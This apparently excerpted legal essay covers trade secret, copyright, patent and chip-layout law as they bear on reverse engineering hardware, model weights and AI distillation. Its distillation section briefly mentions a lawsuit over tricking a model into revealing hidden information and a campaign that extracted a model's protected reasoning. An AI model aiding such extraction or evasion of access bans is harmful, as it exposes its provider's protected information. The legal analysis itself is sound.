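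The company with the leaked scan can be liable even if it stole nothing, if it uses the secret and has reason to know that it came from someone who owed the maker a duty of secrecy. The "confidential" mark makes it hard for the company to claim it didn't know. The company can also be liable for using a scan that arrived by mistake, if it realises this before it has materially changed its position, perhaps by investing in production. But the mark alone doesn't make the drawing a secret. A maker that sent copies to hundreds of repairers without any confidentiality agreement might fail the legal test of taking reasonable measures to protect the secret.

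The company might argue that it could have learned the same things by buying the device. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* rejects this defence, citing a 1988 ruling that what matters is whether access required improper means. The company could still succeed by showing that anyone could quickly read the information off the product, because such information is readily ascertainable and was never a secret. A multimeter can show within minutes how two exposed chips connect, whereas Schlaepfer had to sand through ten layers to trace the CM5. A court could therefore treat parts of one schematic differently. Version C's chip design would hardly count as readily ascertainable, because recovering it takes months of laboratory work.

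The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) draws much the same line. A person may observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is on the market, unless a valid legal duty forbids it. Copying a document without authorisation is unlawful if the secret can be deduced from it. The directive also covers "infringing goods", whose design, functioning or production significantly benefits from a misused secret. If the seller knew or should have known about the misuse, selling a clone can therefore be unlawful even when it contains nothing copied from the scan. A court can order the clone to be recalled or destroyed.

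### Why courts protect reverse engineering

US state trade secret law prohibits theft and breaches of confidence, but it allows independent invention and reverse engineering. An inventor who wants protection against those has to get a patent, which means publishing the invention and accepting a time limit. The US Supreme Court explained this difference in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), where it ruled that state trade secret law did not conflict with federal patent law. Kewanee had spent 17 years and more than $1 million learning to grow a 17-inch crystal for radiation detectors. Former employees joined a new competitor, Bicron, which grew one within about eight months of its founding.

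In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft* (1989, available from WIPO), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that banned using a finished boat hull to make a mould for copies. Bonito's unpatented hull had been on public sale for more than six years. The Court objected that the law gave every hull, however ordinary, something like a patent that never expired. It added that taking products apart often leads to improvements, and that the threat of copying encourages inventors to develop something patentable.

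The decision limits US states but not Congress, which created a separate right in boat hull designs in 1998. States can still stop a copier from misleading customers about who made the product, so even if the buyer is free to copy the board, they can't sell the copy under the maker's logo.

### Copyright and patents

Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* explains that copyright protects expression but not ideas, systems or methods of operation. Copying the scan can infringe the copyright in the drawing, but building the circuit it describes generally doesn't. Whether converting the drawing to a netlist infringes is less clear, because a court could treat the netlist as either a list of facts or a reworked version of the drawing.

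Copyright matters more for firmware. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a case against a company that sold Apple II clones, a US appeals court held that copyright covers programs stored in a computer's ROM. An exact clone of any version of the device needs a copy of the maker's firmware and would normally infringe, but a functional equivalent with its own firmware need not. In *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, US courts allowed companies to copy a console maker's code temporarily to work out how it functioned, because they then wrote their own.

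US law separately forbids breaking encryption that controls access to a copyrighted work, with a narrow exception for making programs work together. A rival that breaks the device's encryption to read the firmware could violate this rule even if it never copies the firmware into a product.

A patent owner can stop a rival from making the device even if the rival has never seen it. The owner has to publish how the invention works, so a rival can look for a way around the patent. A rival can also wait for the patent to expire, usually 20 years after filing. Patents may also cover AI methods. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reports a Texas company's allegation, so far unproven, that Anthropic used the company's patented methods to train Claude. Guan, in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, argues that patents on models seldom survive the US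 rules against patenting abstract ideas or the requirement to explain an invention fully.

### Chip layouts in the United States and China

The US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 protects a "mask work", the three-dimensional pattern of a chip's layers. The statute, published in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Protection of Semiconductor Chip Products*, lets a rival reproduce the pattern solely to teach, analyse or evaluate it, and use what it learns in an original layout of its own. A rival may therefore photograph every layer of version C's accelerator to study it, but may not have a foundry manufacture the same pattern.

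The right protects a chip's layout but not its logic, so it may offer little protection against a rival that recovers the netlist and moves it to another foundry, which requires a new layout anyway. Copying a single valuable block can still infringe. In *Brooktree v. AMD* (1992), a US appeals court upheld a verdict against AMD over a memory cell repeated across much of the chip, even though AMD had extensive records of its own design work.

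China revised its equivalent rules in 2026, for the first time since 2001. The official text, China's State Council's *集成电路布图设计保护条例* (2026) (*Regulations on the Protection of Layout Designs of Integrated Circuits*), took effect on 15 October. It resembles the US Act in several ways:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Start of protection | Registration or first sale anywhere, whichever is earlier | Only on registration |
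| Deadline to apply | Two years after first sale anywhere | The same |
| Term | Ten years | Ten years from application or first sale, and never beyond 15 years from creation |
| Analysis and original redesign | Allowed | Allowed |
| Damages | Losses plus any further profits, or up to $250,000 per layout | Losses or profits, or a multiple of the licence fee; up to five times as much for serious, deliberate copying |
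| Sellers who didn't know | Pay a reasonable royalty after they learn | The same, for existing stock and orders |

Under the Chinese rules, copying any original part of a registered layout infringes the owner's rights, but a company may use an identical layout that it created independently. If a deliberate copier made 10 million yuan, a court could award up to 50 million yuan plus the owner's reasonable costs.

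Applicants now have to state which parts of the layout are original and what those parts do. This should make the limits of the right clearer, according to Li's *China Strengthens Protection and Utilization of Layout-Designs of Integrated Circuits* (2026). It also gives a rival specific claims to challenge. China IP Law Update's *China’s Revised Circuit Layout Design Regulations Cover Photonic and Quantum Integrated Circuits* (2026) explains that anyone can now formally request that a registration be cancelled, whereas third parties could previously only suggest it. A cancelled right is treated as if it had never existed.

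Another drawback of registration for a secretive maker is that the public can ask to see the registered layout on paper, though not in electronic form. But a maker that misses the two-year deadline can't use these rules to stop a Chinese factory from copying its chip exactly. Foreign companies qualify if they first sell the chip in China or come from a country with a relevant treaty. The rules are less than two months old, so it's too early to tell how often courts will award the higher damages.

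### Contracts and clean rooms

A contract can forbid what these rights allow. The European Union's directive allows contractual bans on reverse engineering, though other laws may limit them. EU software law, for example, overrides terms that forbid decompiling a program when this is necessary to make another program work with it. A contract binds only the parties to it. A developer who signs an agreement to receive a prototype may be barred from taking it apart, but someone who buys the finished product second-hand has probably not agreed to any such term.

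In clean-room design, one team examines a product and writes a specification of what it does. A lawyer checks that the specification contains no copied code, and then a second team that has never seen the original builds a new version from the specification. Phoenix Technologies used this method in 1984 to write a compatible version of the IBM PC's built-in software. The method works well against copyright claims because the second team can't have copied code it never saw. It doesn't help against patent claims, since someone can infringe a patent even with independent work.

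Splitting the work between two teams also does not make a stolen schematic safe to use. If the first team writes its specification from the leaked scan, the specification may contain the maker's secrets in different words. The second team may be innocent, but the company that employs both knows where the information came from. US law covers knowledge "derived from or through" a wrongdoer, and the EU directive covers secrets obtained indirectly.

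The company's best hope is to discard the scan and everything based on it, buy a device, and start again with engineers who have never seen the scan. It should keep dated records of how those engineers learned each fact. This could make the new design lawful, but the company would still be liable for what it had already done with the scan.

### The legal status of weights

Weights are hard to fit into any of these categories. US copyright requires a human author, but a training program sets the weights. Guan says weights usually fall outside copyright and may be unpatentable, but are protected as trade secrets if their owner keeps them secret. Version A's weights qualify easily as trade secrets as long as they stay on the maker's servers, so stealing the file would clearly be misappropriation.

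Version B is harder because every customer receives a copy of the model. If the model file is unencrypted, a buyer can find it by ordinary inspection, and the maker may struggle to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the file secret. Encryption would help the maker show this. But the buyer could still argue that extracting the file is reverse engineering of a product it owns, and it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

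If the weights are built into a chip's wiring, as in Liu and colleagues' design, the chip-layout right might protect the wiring pattern. It probably wouldn't protect the weights themselves, so a rival might be able to read them off the chip and store them in ordinary memory.

### Whether distillation infringes any right

Courts have not yet settled whether distilling a competitor's model is unlawful. Sarah Tishler, who specialises in trade secret cases, said in June that the answer wasn't clear (Beck Reed Riden, *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, 2026). Lee's *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) argues that it depends on how the rival got access to the model and which contracts or statutes limited that access.

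Copyright looks like the weakest claim. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, rules out a copyright claim because distillation doesn't copy a model's code and because purely AI-generated text has no human author. Philipp (2026), in *From Prompt to Clone*, finds infringement unlikely. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office rejected arguments that foreign distillation called for a change in the law, according to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*.

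How trade secret law applies to distillation is more disputed. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out both sides. A rival that pays for access to a model, studies its answers and builds a competitor resembles one that buys a device and takes it apart. But distillation may capture what the model has learned at great expense, as well as the finished product's behaviour.

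Sokhansanj thinks a trade secret claim is very unlikely to succeed, because anyone with an account can get the same kind of answers. The best precedent for the AI companies is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a US appeals court let a claim proceed over the mass collection of insurance quotes, even though each quote was public. But that case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. In a more recent lawsuit, the plaintiff claimed that tricking a model into revealing hidden information was misappropriation, but the parties settled before a ruling.

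Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but in July 2026 he saw no evidence that they had. OpenAI has since described a campaign that extracted protected reasoning, which would support a stronger claim than the ones he considered.

US officials have gone further than the courts. In September, the FBI, NSA and CISA called the Chinese campaigns theft of trade secrets, according to Egypt Independent. The Treasury secretary threatened to put companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, if their distillation amounted to intellectual property theft. He didn't explain when it would. A House committee had already advanced a bill in April that would authorise sanctions.

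How a rival gets access may matter more than the distillation. Breaking a provider's terms of service can be a breach of contract, but since the Supreme Court's *Van Buren* decision in 2021 it generally doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. Using false accounts to get around a ban might violate that law. For version A, a rival that buys 1,000 devices and asks them questions mainly risks a contract claim. If the maker blocks those devices and the rival forges new identities for them, the rival also risks a hacking charge.

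### Enforcement across borders

Patents and chip-layout rights apply only in the countries that grant them. If the maker has no patent in the rival's country, the rival can build the invention and sell it there. The maker can still try to block imports into other countries, but this doesn't stop sales in the rival's home market. Under the US chip law, importing a speaker that contains an infringing chip counts as importing the chip, and customs can seize the speaker. EU courts can ban imports of goods made with stolen trade secrets.

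US trade secret law reaches further, covering conduct abroad if the offender is American or if someone did something in the United States to further the theft. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), an appeals court let Motorola recover profits that Hytera, a Chinese competitor, had made from worldwide radio sales, partly because Hytera had marketed the radios in the United States. The court didn't allow copyright damages for the foreign sales.

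Collecting such an award is difficult if the rival has no assets in the country where it lost. The EU directive doesn't harmonise the rules on which court hears a case or how other countries enforce its judgment, so the maker has to rely on other laws and agreements. To bring a contract claim over distillation, the maker must also find out who was behind the false accounts. Even if it wins, it may be unable to check whether a foreign company has deleted the student model. Sanctions don't require a court judgment, but Sokhansanj thinks they may work better as punishment than as a way to stop distillation.
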